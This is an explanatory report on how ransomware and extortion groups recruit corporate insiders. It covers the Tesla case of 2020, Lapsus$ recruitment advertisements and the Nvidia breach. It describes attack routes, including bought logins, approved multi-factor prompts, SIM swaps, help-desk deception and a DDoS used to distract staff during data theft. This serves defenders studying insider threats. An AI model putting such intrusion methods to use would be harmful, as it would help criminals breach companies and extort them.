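# Recruitment of corporate insiders by ransomware and extortion groups

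## Why would an extortion group pay an employee?

Ransomware and data-extortion groups sometimes recruit corporate insiders by offering employees or contractors money to help attack the companies where they work. This means telling a stranger about a planned attack, a risk the groups can avoid with their other main methods, which are exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords and deceiving staff. Some groups take the risk because of how extortion earns money and what an employee can do that an outsider cannot.

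### How extortion makes money

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Data extortion means stealing data and demanding payment not to publish or sell it, with or without encryption. Many attacks now do both. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle et al., 2026) found suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, handled in 2025, up from 57% the year before. Groups that steal data usually run a leak site, where they name victims and publish stolen files. Most of the companies named there refused to pay or broke off negotiations.

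Some people write ransomware and others carry out the attacks. At ALPHV BlackCat, a group with more than 1,000 victims, developers built the ransomware and maintained the websites behind it. Affiliates, criminals who use a ransomware group's tools and share the ransom with it, chose and attacked the targets. The US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026) reports that Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, who all worked in cybersecurity, agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, leaving the three men roughly $960,000.

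An affiliate also needs initial access, the first foothold in a victim's network, such as a working login. Access brokers obtain this access and sell it to other criminals. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian whom a US court sentenced to 81 months in March 2026, was a broker for the Yanluowang ransomware group, among others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026), he looked for weaknesses in company networks, sold access to them, and also took a share of the ransom when a victim paid. Sharing the ransom with whoever provides access is thus an established practice, and a gang that offers an employee a percentage is offering a broker's terms to someone who already has access. In October 2026, TrendAI, a security firm that is part of Trend Micro, called access the core commodity of the ransomware economy, ahead of the ransomware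 itself.

The most developed explanation of why gangs would turn to bribes comes from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims. According to its *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), ransomware crews a decade ago did everything themselves, with cheap access and few overheads. Then companies improved their backups and fewer of them paid, so the criminals added data theft and took on affiliates to attack more victims. They now had to pay for brokers, data storage, leak sites and even call centres to harass victims. Meanwhile, victims became less willing to pay for silence. In the third quarter of 2025, victims paid in 23% of all Coveware's cases and 19% of those that involved only data theft. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15%, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly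 advised* (2026). Victims had reason to be sceptical, because when police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete.

Coveware infers that thinner profits push gangs towards large companies that can afford a large ransom. Those companies tend to patch their software promptly, which blocks the easier ways in, so gangs turn to deception and bribery. Its main evidence is that in 2025 the Medusa gang, which Coveware had regarded as opportunistic and content with easy victims, offered a BBC employee a share of a future ransom for access through his work computer. The general mechanism is plausible, and *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise says that cybercriminals typically innovate because a revenue stream has closed.

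One approach to one employee is weak evidence that the whole trade has changed, though, and the premise that income is falling holds better for some attacks than for others. Sophos, a security company, found in 2026 that 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average of the previous four years. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* reported that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. The samples differ (Coveware counts its own clients and includes cases without encryption), but the fall in income looks clearest where criminals steal data without encrypting it.

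Falling profits can also push gangs away from bribery. Sadayappan and colleagues saw signs of a move towards smaller companies with weaker security, which gangs can breach without bribing anyone. Coveware also describes the Akira group doing well from many small attacks. Some victims still pay large sums. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment among Coveware's clients was $1.88 million against a median of $150,000, mostly because a few law firms paid heavily to keep client records private. Bribery therefore makes economic sense mainly for gangs that go after rich and well-defended targets.

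### What an employee can supply

Help from inside comes in several forms, and some of them involve no hacking at all.

- A login. The account is real and the company expects to see it in use. NCC Group (2026), a British security firm, names IT and technical staff as common targets, because one of their accounts can open many systems.
- Approval of a multi-factor prompt. Multi-factor authentication is a login check that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. A criminal with a stolen password fails that check unless the account's owner approves the login.
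- Malware run from inside. The employee starts the criminals' program on a company machine, which is what a gang wanted from a Tesla employee in 2020.
- Data lookups. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* describes a case from September 2026 in which US authorities accused a former employee of a financial institution of looking up customers' account details. Her alleged accomplices used them in nearly $1 million of fraudulent transfers.
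- Knowledge. Martino, one of the three BlackCat affiliates, had a day job negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. BlackCat attackers paid him for his clients' confidential negotiating positions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026). That information opened no network, but it helped the attackers push each ransom as high as it would go.
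- Authority to approve an action. An employee of a phone carrier can carry out a SIM swap, which moves a victim's phone number to a criminal's SIM card. Login codes sent by text message then reach the criminal.

An extortion group may value an employee's authority most. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, published in August 2026, draws on two years of observing criminal forums and messaging channels. It concludes that the most valuable insiders have authority over workflows as well as access to systems, so they can approve a transaction, restore a locked account or override a fraud check. A stolen password lets an outsider log in as an employee, but it does not give the outsider a sign-off that a colleague or customer will accept.

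How far this ranking applies to extortion is less certain, because much of the market that TrendAI studied serves fraud, with examples including false refunds, reinstated social media accounts and fake delivery scans. Pogorelec (2026), in *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*, reports a similar mix from the intelligence firm Intel 471, including account takeovers and shipment manipulation. A ransomware affiliate wants to get into a network, and an ordinary login may be enough for that. Coveware found that intruders in the second quarter of 2026 kept abusing password resets, multi-factor resets and help desks, and extortionists can use a help-desk worker's authority to grant those resets as readily as fraudsters can.

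### Who counts as a recruited insider

The phrase "insider threat" covers people who have little in common, and any count of insiders depends on which of them it includes.

A recruited insider is an employee or contractor who knowingly helps an outside criminal after being approached or answering an advertisement. The Medusa gang tried to recruit a BBC employee this way. NCC Group notes that the gang raised its offer when the first approach failed.

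Some insiders advertise access or services to criminals without being approached. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*, an article on the full TrendAI study, mentions listings that range from logins for a government-linked platform to administrator-level control inside large enterprises. The gang doesn't have to search for a willing employee, but it has to judge whether the seller has what the listing offers.

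Some employees help extortion groups without knowing it or being paid. In one 2025 case that Sadayappan and colleagues describe, a criminal posed as help-desk staff in a workplace chat and persuaded an employee to install a remote-assistance program. The intrusion ended with CLOP ransomware on the company's network.

Some attackers get inside a company under a false identity. According to Coveware, people working for Silent Ransom, a data-theft group also known as Luna Moth, walked into law offices posing as IT staff and persuaded employees to let them use the firm's computers. Coveware also mentions North Koreans who get hired as remote workers and steal data before their employer dismisses them.

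An employee may also extort the employer alone. In November 2023, Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, set up tasks that deleted administrator accounts and shut down servers. He then demanded about 20 bitcoin, worth some $750,000 at the time, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (2026). *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports that he was sentenced to 32 months. The case shows how much damage one administrator can do, but it isn't evidence about recruitment because no gang was involved.

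### Paying an employee compared with other ways in

A gang considering a bribe has three main alternatives. The table shows what each route requires and the risks it poses to the criminal. The last column is an inference from how the routes work, because nobody has measured these risks side by side.

| Route | What the criminal needs | What it exposes the criminal to |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | A flaw that the company has not fixed, and the tools to use it | Technical traces, but no witness |
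| Buying a stolen login | A seller, and a password that still works | A seller who may cheat, or may talk after an arrest |
| Phishing, by message or phone | A believable story and often a fluent caller | An employee who sees through it and raises the alarm |
| Paying an insider | A willing employee with the right access, and terms that both sides trust | A person who knows the plan in advance and can report it or testify later |

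Software flaws are the most common way in for outside attackers in the broadest data. Verizon attributes 31% of breaches to them, 16% to phishing and 13% to stolen logins. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust through an invented scenario, often by phone. These figures leave out breaches that involved misuse by insiders, so they cannot show where bribery ranks. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, flaws accounted for a third of intrusions, and stolen logins for 21% of those where investigators identified the route. Coveware, however, put phishing and other social engineering first in the second quarter of 2026. The difference is probably due in part to which cases were counted. Sadayappan and colleagues at Mandiant excluded attacks that involved only data theft, and they note that phone deception was common in prominent campaigns of that kind but absent from the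 ransomware cases they examined.

An extortion group has little reason to pay an employee of an ordinary company, because it can usually exploit an unfixed software flaw or cheaply buy access that someone else has already gained. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, and that the median fix took 43 days. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts the average price of ready-made access at $439 in the first half of 2026. SANS, a security training institute, cites Mandiant's finding that 30% of intrusions began with access gained by an earlier intruder, double the share of the year before.

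At a well-defended company, software is patched and a bought password may fail at the multi-factor check. Coveware considers deception and bribery often the only ways into such networks. Deception has large advantages over bribery. It can produce the same login or approved prompt without giving the employee a share, and an employee who never understood what was happening has much less to tell the police. But deception takes labour. Leaked documents described in *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) suggest that the group's callers and technical attackers worked together to manipulate a single target.

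An extortion group may pay an employee for help that it could not get through deception. A deceived employee may give up a password once and realise the mistake an hour later, while a willing one can look up records week after week, explain which systems hold the valuable data, or approve a request that would make an honest colleague suspicious. However, recruiting an employee risks exposing the group before the attack begins. The group must reveal its interest in the company and roughly what it wants done, and an employee who refuses can report this to the employer or the police, as the Tesla employee did in 2020. A group has most reason to accept that risk when the target is rich and well defended, and when the job needs sustained help from someone with the right knowledge.

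## What happened when a gang tried to recruit a Tesla employee in 2020?

In August 2020 the FBI secretly recorded a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, bargaining with a Tesla employee over the price of putting malware on the company's network. The employee had reported Kriuchkov days earlier, and the attack never took place. The recordings show in unusual detail how a gang makes such an offer and how far it will raise the price.

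The main record of the case is the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn affidavit by Michael Hughes, an FBI agent in Reno, Nevada. Hughes refers to Tesla only as "Victim Company A" and does not name the employee. The company's side comes from Charles Finfrock, who described the investigation in *Human Intelligence Recruitment of an Employee to Deliver Ransomware with Charles Finfrock* (2021), from the security firm Nisos. An earlier Nisos podcast page, *Tesla's Charles Finfrock* (2020), listed him as Tesla's insider threat programme manager a few weeks before the approach.

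### The approach

Kriuchkov and the employee had known each other in 2016 but, according to Finfrock, had since lost touch. Kriuchkov got the employee's number from a mutual acquaintance and messaged him on WhatsApp on 16 July 2020, saying he would be travelling in the United States and would like to visit. The employee invited him to come, as long as it was before 7 August.

Kriuchkov landed in New York on 28 July on a tourist visa, flew on to San Francisco and drove to Nevada on 31 July. He spent the weekend on outings with the employee and two of the employee's associates, first to natural pools in California and then to Lake Tahoe. He paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at his hotel. The employee noticed that he did not want to appear in photographs. Hughes commented that people who recruit for crime or espionage often spend extravagantly on their targets.

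At the end of the weekend, Kriuchkov asked to see the employee alone to discuss "business". They had dinner on 3 August and then drank heavily at a bar until last call. Kriuchkov said he had really come to the United States to see the employee. He said he worked for a "group" that paid employees to introduce malware into their companies' networks, and that it would pay $500,000 for this job, in cash or bitcoin. When the employee hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own fee. He told the employee to think it over and tell nobody, and said he was leaving for Los Angeles the next day.

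The gang's reason for picking this man is uncertain. ClearanceJobs' *Tesla Insider Works with FBI to Turn the Tables* (2020), written by the former CIA officer Christopher Burgess, infers that the gang had studied the company and sought a Russian-speaking employee who was not a US citizen. That description of the employee is plausible, because he and Kriuchkov spoke Russian in the recorded meetings and Hughes noted that the employee had not asked for help with immigration or citizenship. The idea that the gang studied the company first has less support, because an old acquaintance with a job at a rich company would explain the choice just as well. Finfrock did not know the reason either, but he guessed that the earlier relationship and the man's physical access to the network mattered most, since the employee had no technical role or special privileges. IT staff may be more common targets,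 as NCC Group reported, but this gang was prepared to pay an ordinary worker.

### The planned attack

Kriuchkov admitted that he did not understand the technical side very well, but he and an associate described the plan in enough detail to reconstruct it:

1. The employee would tell the gang about Tesla's network permissions and procedures, so that it could write malware to suit them.
2. He would introduce the malware, either from a USB stick or by opening an email attachment.
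3. The gang would flood the company's systems with junk traffic from outside, known as a distributed denial-of-service attack. Security staff would be busy with the flood and would believe that they had beaten it off.
4. Meanwhile the malware would copy data out of the network.
5. The gang would threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid. According to the employee, Kriuchkov said it expected about $4 million.

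Step 1 required the employee to discuss the network repeatedly, which is more than the phrase "installing malware" suggests. Deception rarely produces such sustained help. Finfrock thought the long exchange was typical of real operations, because a gang wants to be sure of its way in before paying for a tool customized for one company. Kriuchkov put the cost of that tool at $250,000.

The affidavit describes a data extortion scheme and doesn't mention encrypting Tesla's files, though news reports usually call it a ransomware plot. Finfrock recalled that Kriuchkov told the employee the gang also encrypted victims' data, after first stealing a copy in case the victim had backups. The gang may well have intended both. However, the claim about encryption rests on Finfrock's memory of what the employee told him, while Kriuchkov later admitted in court that the plan included stealing data and threatening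 to publish it.

### The report to Tesla

The employee told his manager, who told the site's security officer. The officer then phoned Finfrock with what he called "a weird story". Finfrock first checked that the employee did not have a habit of making odd reports. He then spoke to the security officer, the manager and finally the employee, all within hours. The story was consistent, and Tesla reported it to the FBI.

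Hughes gave no date for the report. Finfrock recalled getting the call on a Monday or Tuesday morning, which suggests Tuesday 4 August, the morning after the proposal. By 7 August, when FBI agents watched and recorded the next meeting, the employee was working with them as a confidential source. He asked for no payment, and Hughes attributed his cooperation to patriotism and a sense of obligation to Tesla.

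From then on, Kriuchkov was negotiating with someone who did not intend to do the job, which affects how to interpret every figure they discussed.

### How $500,000 became $1 million

The two men met five more times. The table follows the money through those meetings.

| Date in August 2020 | Payment for the job | Payment in advance | How the FBI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kriuchkov offers $500,000, plus an unstated part of his own fee | None mentioned | The employee's report |
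| 7 | The employee asks for $1 million | The employee asks for $50,000, and Kriuchkov calls this reasonable | Recording |
| 17 | Still under discussion | An associate offers to set money aside but will release it only after the job | Recording |
| 18 | The gang agrees to $1 million | The gang refuses | Monitored meeting |
| 19 | $1 million | The gang agrees to between $8,500 and $11,000 in bitcoin | Recording |
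| 21 | $1 million | Kriuchkov says the transfer will come later | Monitored meeting |

The employee first demanded the $1 million that most accounts describe as the gang's offer. On 7 August, in Kriuchkov's car at a petrol station, the employee said that the request had caused him a lot of stress and that he would need more money. When Kriuchkov asked how much, the employee said $1 million. Kriuchkov replied that he understood but would have to ask the gang.

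Kriuchkov also said that the gang was paying him $500,000 to recruit the employee, and that he would hand over $300,000 to $450,000 of it. Later in the same conversation he said he would be content to keep as little as $50,000. When the gang accepted the employee's price on 18 August, Kriuchkov said it had cut his fee to $250,000. If his figures were true, the total the gang would pay the two men rose from $1 million to $1.25 million, and the cut in his fee covered half of the employee's increase.

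Press accounts soon omitted this history. Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, wrote that the hackers had offered the employee $1 million, and the US Department of Justice's arrest announcement, *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, gives the same figure. Both accounts are accurate for 18 August but leave out who had named the figure. At the sentencing in 2021, the judge put the offer at $500,000.

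The difference matters when using the case to estimate the price of an insider. The gang hoped to pay its opening offer, but was willing to promise the higher figure to a man who could ask for anything because he lost nothing if it walked away. An employee who really wanted the money might have settled for much less than $1 million. The gang also risked little by promising that much, since it would owe nothing until the malware was in place.

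The gang was reluctant to pay in advance. The employee asked for $50,000 first so that the gang could not use him and then refuse to pay. Kriuchkov asked what would stop the employee from taking the money and doing nothing. On 17 August he telephoned an associate abroad, and the two of them suggested escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done what they agreed. The employee still wanted cash he could count on. The next day Kriuchkov said that the gang never paid its helpers in advance and would not start now. He offered instead to record a video of himself promising the $1 million, as a kind of contract.

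A day later the gang relented and agreed to send roughly $10,000, a fifth of what the employee had asked for. Kriuchkov said this was because the employee was not happy. But at the last meeting, on 21 August, Kriuchkov said that the project was delayed and no money was coming yet. He told the employee to do nothing until the bitcoin arrived. He said that the gang was finishing another job that promised a large payout, and that the advance was not its priority.

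The employee had received nothing by then. The FBI had arranged to set up the bitcoin wallet for him, so its agents could see any transfer. Finfrock also said that, as far as he knew, no money ever changed hands.

### How Kriuchkov tried to persuade him

Kriuchkov used friendship before he mentioned money. He visited the employee, went on outings with him and paid for dinners, and made his proposal only when the two were alone. Finfrock believed that Kriuchkov had spent the weekend reviving the relationship and judging how the employee felt about risk. The friendship also helped Kriuchkov get further meetings. When the employee tried to put him off on 7 August, Kriuchkov answered that he had not driven for 12 hours to be turned away, and the employee gave in.

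After making the proposal, Kriuchkov mostly tried to ease the employee's fear of getting caught. He said on 7 August that the gang had an inside helper at every company it had targeted. He claimed that the oldest of these projects was three and a half years old and that its helper still worked for the company. He also said the gang's technical staff would make sure that nobody could trace the malware to the employee. According to Finfrock, Kriuchkov added that opening an infected email would look like an innocent mistake.

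Kriuchkov then said the gang could make the attack appear to come from another person at Tesla, if there was someone the employee wanted "to teach a lesson". He seems to have meant this as an extra benefit, but it should have worried any employee considering the offer, because the gang could frame its own helper in the same way.

Hughes described no threats. Kriuchkov said that the gang had other projects and would drop this one if they could not agree. The employee himself raised the possibility of coercion. When asked what would make him keep his side of the deal after receiving an advance, he answered that the gang would surely find some way to put pressure on him.

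### What the FBI observed and what Kriuchkov claimed

The evidence for the recruitment attempt is strong. Agents confirmed that Kriuchkov entered the country, hired a car, booked a hotel and bought a phone. They read the WhatsApp messages on the employee's phone, and recorded or monitored all five meetings from 7 August onwards. The account of the 3 August conversation comes only from the employee, but Kriuchkov repeated much of it on tape four days later, and Hughes wrote that the investigation had not found anything false in what the employee reported. Hughes worked from summary translations of the Russian, not full transcripts, so the exact wording could change.

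A recording of Kriuchkov does not prove that what he said was true, for example about earlier victims. On various days he said that the gang had carried out such projects successfully several times, that he had worked on two himself, that one victim had bargained a ransom down from $6 million to $4 million, and that another project had failed because of the inside helper. He named some of the companies to the employee, but the affidavit does not identify them. He had good reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to convince a nervous man that the scheme was safe. Before the call of 17 August he asked the employee not to mention that he had talked about other victims. He may have given away real secrets, or he may not have wanted his associate to hear what he had invented.

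Burgess pointed to the travel company CWT as a possible match. It paid a ransom of about $4.5 million on 27 July 2020, the day before Kriuchkov arrived in the United States. The only evidence ClearanceJobs gives is the timing and the similar amount, and neither shows that an insider helped to attack CWT. Finfrock said the Tesla approach might have been the gang's first or twentieth attempt at this technique.

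It is also unclear who was behind Kriuchkov. The affidavit contains a few names and nicknames, including "Kisa" and "Pasha". Ritter, Bajak and Sonner reported in *Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla* that prosecutors charged nobody else. They also quoted Brett Callow, an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, who thought that sending a man in person was risky enough that it could point to an intelligence operation, but added that criminals might simply have decided to take the risk. According to the employee, Kriuchkov said that one member of the gang held a senior post at a Russian government bank. Prosecutors never alleged a link to the Russian state. Two weeks of haggling over fees and advances are consistent with a gang that wanted money, although spies using extortion as a cover might have haggled too.

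### Arrest, plea and sentence

By 21 August Kriuchkov had given the employee a phone for communicating with the gang and was preparing to leave the country. Finfrock said this prompted the FBI to act. Agents contacted Kriuchkov, who drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket. The FBI arrested him there on 22 August.

The court papers did not name Tesla, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, soon effectively confirmed that it was the target. *Elon Musk confirms thwarted cyberattack at Nevada Gigafactory* (Thorbecke, 2020) quotes his Twitter reply to a news report about the plot: "Much appreciated. This was a serious attack."

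A grand jury then indicted Kriuchkov, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Computer Network*. He pleaded guilty on 18 March 2021 to one count of conspiracy to intentionally damage a protected computer. According to the department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, he and others had conspired to recruit the employee, steal the company's data and extort the company by threatening to disclose the data. The plea confirms the core of the FBI's account but not the stories about earlier victims.

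The offence carried up to five years in prison, but Fortune's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) reported that the plea agreement was expected to limit the term to 10 months. On 24 May 2021, Judge Miranda Du sentenced Kriuchkov to 10 months. The Independent's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021), which carries the Associated Press report from the hearing, notes that he had already spent nine months in custody and would stay there until his deportation. He also had to pay about $14,825 for the time the company spent on the investigation, and faced three years of supervision if he stayed in the United States or returned.

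Finfrock thought the early report had helped to keep the sentence short. Tesla's only measurable loss was staff time, so prosecutors could show the court little harm. He called this "a little bit of a loophole" in the justice system, because attackers have less to answer for when a company is better at stopping them.

### What one foiled attempt can prove

The case shows that at least one gang considered an insider worth a transatlantic trip, more than three weeks of a recruiter's time and a promise of $1 million. As far as outside experts knew, gangs did not normally do this. Charles Carmakal of the security firm FireEye told Ritter and colleagues that the gang could have attempted the attack from thousands of miles away without putting anyone at risk.

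It is unknown whether the plan would have worked. Kriuchkov said the gang would need ten to twelve days after reaching a deal to prepare the malware, and the FBI arrested him four days after the gang accepted the employee's price, so the malware may never have existed. It is also unknown whether the gang would have paid. It had agreed to every large payment due after the job but failed to make the one small payment due beforehand.

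The case is also little evidence of how often employees accept such offers. It became public because the employee reported it, and there would be no court record of employees who accepted without being caught or who refused and told no one. Finfrock believed that insiders help in the vast majority of ransomware attacks and raise the chance of success by a factor of 10 or even 50. He acknowledged relying on his own experience and gave no figures to support either estimate. Testing them would take cases in which an employee accepted, or counts that cover many companies, rather than a single refusal.

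## How did Lapsus$ use insiders, and did one open Nvidia's network?

In March 2022, about a year and a half after the FBI arrested Kriuchkov, a hacking group called Lapsus$ publicly advertised for employees who would let it into their companies' networks. Microsoft found that recruited employees helped the group enter some of its targets. No public evidence shows that an insider helped Lapsus$ breach the chip company Nvidia in February 2022.

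### A teenage group that extorted without ransomware

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) is the fullest account of the group. The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, described a loose group with eight to ten known members, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. Several were teenagers. From late 2021 they attacked dozens of companies and government agencies and boasted about the attacks on the messaging service Telegram.

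Microsoft (2022), which tracked Lapsus$ as DEV-0537, found that the group extorted victims without using ransomware, though some security companies called it a ransomware gang. Lapsus$ copied data, often deleted the victim's systems afterwards, and sometimes published what it had taken without demanding anything.

It is unclear whether Lapsus$ earned much from this. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone had paid the group a ransom, but other experts said some victims had paid. The group claimed to want only money, but researchers suspected it also acted for fame, amusement or political reasons.

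Experts disagreed about which attacks Lapsus$ had carried out, because its members also worked with other groups. The Board therefore studied several related groups together, and many of its findings describe all of them.

### The advertisements

Lapsus$ posted its best-known recruitment advertisement on its Telegram channel on 10 March 2022. According to the security company Rapid7, the group wanted employees in telecommunications, software and gaming, call centres, and server hosting. It asked for access through a VPN, which connects a worker's computer to the company network over the internet, or Citrix, which lets staff use a work desktop remotely. The employee would supply only the initial access, and the group would carry out the rest of the attack.

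According to Microsoft, an employee paid by Lapsus$ had to hand over a login and approve the multi-factor prompt, or let the group take control of a work computer.

Two weeks later, the security news site Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the channel had more than 45,000 subscribers. The gang that targeted Tesla had sent one man to recruit an acquaintance, whereas Lapsus$ could make its offer to thousands of strangers for free. But security staff at the companies it was interested in could also read the offer.

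The choice of industries makes sense because staff in all four can help attackers get into other companies. Call-centre firms often work inside their clients' systems, sometimes with weaker defences than the clients have. The Board found that some companies had never considered these suppliers when assessing their own risks. Phone-carrier staff can carry out SIM swaps, which can expose customers' accounts at other companies.

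Lapsus$ was recruiting insiders before the advertisement, which Rapid7 presented as a departure for a group that had previously relied on phishing. Sources told Krebs on Security that Lapsus$ had been looking for insiders on several social media platforms since at least November 2021. That year, one of its core members used Reddit to offer employees of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs". The Board said the work was SIM swapping.

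Lapsus$ probably took the practice from SIM-swapping fraud. Allison Nixon of the security consultancy Unit 221B, who had followed the members since before the group existed, told Krebs on Security that criminals had long used the same techniques on phone-carrier staff. The group's apparent leader had earlier helped found Recursion Team, which specialised in SIM swaps. The March advertisement extended the method to industries whose employees were less used to being approached.

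Lapsus$ advertised payments of up to $20,000 a week, but there is no evidence that it ever paid that much. A security researcher told the Board about phone shop employees, known as "innies", who received as little as $500 to $1,000 to perform SIM swaps. These payments seem to have been for particular jobs, so they are hard to compare with the weekly rate. The Board noted that jobs in phone shops pay little and involve light vetting, which may help explain why such small bribes were enough.

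Both figures are far below Kriuchkov's opening offer at Tesla, but the Tesla gang hoped to extort a whole company, and a SIM swap affects only one customer. Lapsus$ also offered carrier staff a weekly wage rather than a share of the proceeds. The wage was probably more attractive, because the group may rarely have collected a ransom.

### Bribery among the group's other methods

Recruiting employees was one of several ways in which Lapsus$ got hold of working accounts. Microsoft listed these methods:

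- It bought passwords and session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a user logged in, from criminal forums. It also stole them with malware and searched public code for passwords that developers had left exposed.
- It sent an employee repeated login prompts in the hope that the employee would eventually approve one.
- It used SIM swaps to receive an employee's login codes.
- It broke into employees' personal accounts and used them to reset work passwords.
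- It telephoned help desks, using a native English speaker and personal details gathered beforehand, and asked them to reset the password of a powerful account.
- It paid employees of the target, or of the target's suppliers and business partners.

The best source for the claim that the last method worked is Microsoft, which wrote that it had found instances where the group "successfully gained access to target organizations through recruited employees", including employees of suppliers and partners. Microsoft's security teams were helping victims at the time, so they were in a position to see how intrusions began. However, Microsoft did not name the companies or say how many there were.

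The Board also reported that some of the groups it studied had paid employees and contractors, who handed over credentials, approved login prompts or used their own access to do what the criminals asked. This supports Microsoft's finding but is not fully independent of it, because Microsoft was one of the organisations that briefed the Board.

Neither source measured how often bribery succeeded. The Board wrote that most of the groups used deception extensively to get in and that "some" recruited insiders, which suggests that bribery was less common than deception. A smaller number exploited software flaws, all of which the software's makers had already fixed.

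Lapsus$ could get into a phone carrier's systems without bribing an employee. In April 2022, Krebs on Security (2022) published leaked chats in which the group's members explored T-Mobile's internal systems through employees' accounts. Whenever they lost access to one account, they found or bought another T-Mobile login. The group could buy from thieves the same kind of access that its advertisements asked employees to sell.

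The other attack was on EE, a British mobile network owned by BT. The Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025) describes how the group entered the company's systems and moved more than 900 phone numbers to digital SIM cards it controlled. Members then got into customers' online accounts and took money and cryptocurrency. The judgment attributes these SIM swaps to hacking and mentions no corrupt employee. Someone who controls a carrier's systems can carry out SIM swaps without paying an employee for each one.

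### What Lapsus$ took from Nvidia

Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022. The company said in a statement reported in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* that it had strengthened its network, brought in outside specialists and notified law enforcement. It confirmed that the attackers had taken employee credentials and company information, but said it had found no evidence of ransomware.

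Lapsus$ claimed to have copied one terabyte of data. It first leaked a 20-gigabyte archive, according to Deepwatch's *NVIDIA Confirms Data Was Stolen as Lapsus$ Takes Credit* (2022), and the Board put the total released at about 150 gigabytes. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* records more than 70,000 employee email addresses in the leak, along with scrambled passwords, many of which hackers later cracked. Nvidia had just over 20,000 employees, so Tom's Hardware suggested that the list included former staff and people with several accounts.

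The group also obtained two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program is genuine. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, the software that lets a computer operate a device such as a graphics card. Criminals later used the certificates to sign malware.

Lapsus$'s main demand was that Nvidia remove a limit on how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia had set the limit because it wanted more of the cards to reach gamers. Lapsus$ threatened to publish data about the hardware if the limit stayed. It then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, so that anyone could read and modify the code. According to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*, the group set a deadline of 4 March and threatened to release its files on the company's chips if Nvidia refused.

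Accounts differ on whether Lapsus$ also asked Nvidia for money. SecurityWeek reported that the group had apparently demanded $1 million for the stolen data. The Board instead reported that, after the extortion failed, Lapsus$ tried to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million plus a percentage of the proceeds. It is not known whether anyone bought it. Prosecutors said in court that the group had demanded a ransom, but their reported remarks gave no amount.

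Lapsus$ claimed that Nvidia had tried to hack it back, and said it had started leaking the data in retaliation.

### Was there a paid insider?

Lapsus$ posted its famous advertisement 15 days after Nvidia discovered the breach, so it cannot have recruited anyone for that attack. An insider could still have been involved, since the group had been recruiting since at least the previous November. But the earlier offers whose targets and prices are known went to phone-carrier staff.

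Nvidia did not explain how the attackers got in when it confirmed the theft. The Board described the stolen data and the demand about mining, but it did not explain the entry either. The most specific account comes from the prosecution of two British teenagers in 2023. Gulf News' *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on Grand Theft Auto and Uber* reported prosecutors' claim that the pair had entered Nvidia "by seizing control of two contractors accounts".

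That wording suggests that the hackers stole the accounts or tricked the contractors. A contractor could also have sold a login, but the report mentions no such allegation. Nvidia's senior director for software product security gave evidence at the trial and produced the company's report on the attack. The Court of Appeal's summary of this evidence does not mention a paid insider either, though the judgment dealt mainly with what the jury should have been allowed to hear and is not a full history of the breach. Still, the available evidence points towards compromised contractor accounts, and the idea that someone at Nvidia took a bribe is an assumption.

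The same check for other companies gives a similar result. The table includes the games company Electronic Arts because Nixon linked at least one Lapsus$ member to the 2021 attack on it.

| Target | Reported way in | Evidence of a paid insider |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Two contractors' accounts, according to prosecutors | None |
| Samsung | Not established | None |
| Okta, which manages logins for other companies | The computer of a support contractor at an outsourcing firm | None |
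| Microsoft | One compromised account | None |
| Electronic Arts | A bought session token, then deception of IT support, according to the hackers | None |
| Companies that Microsoft did not name | Recruited employees of the target, a supplier or a partner | Microsoft's own findings |

The Board recorded the theft of 190 gigabytes of source code from Samsung but not how the theft began. Rapid7 said that the attacks before the March advertisement had relied on phishing. That would include the attacks on Samsung and Nvidia, but Rapid7 offered no evidence specific to either company.

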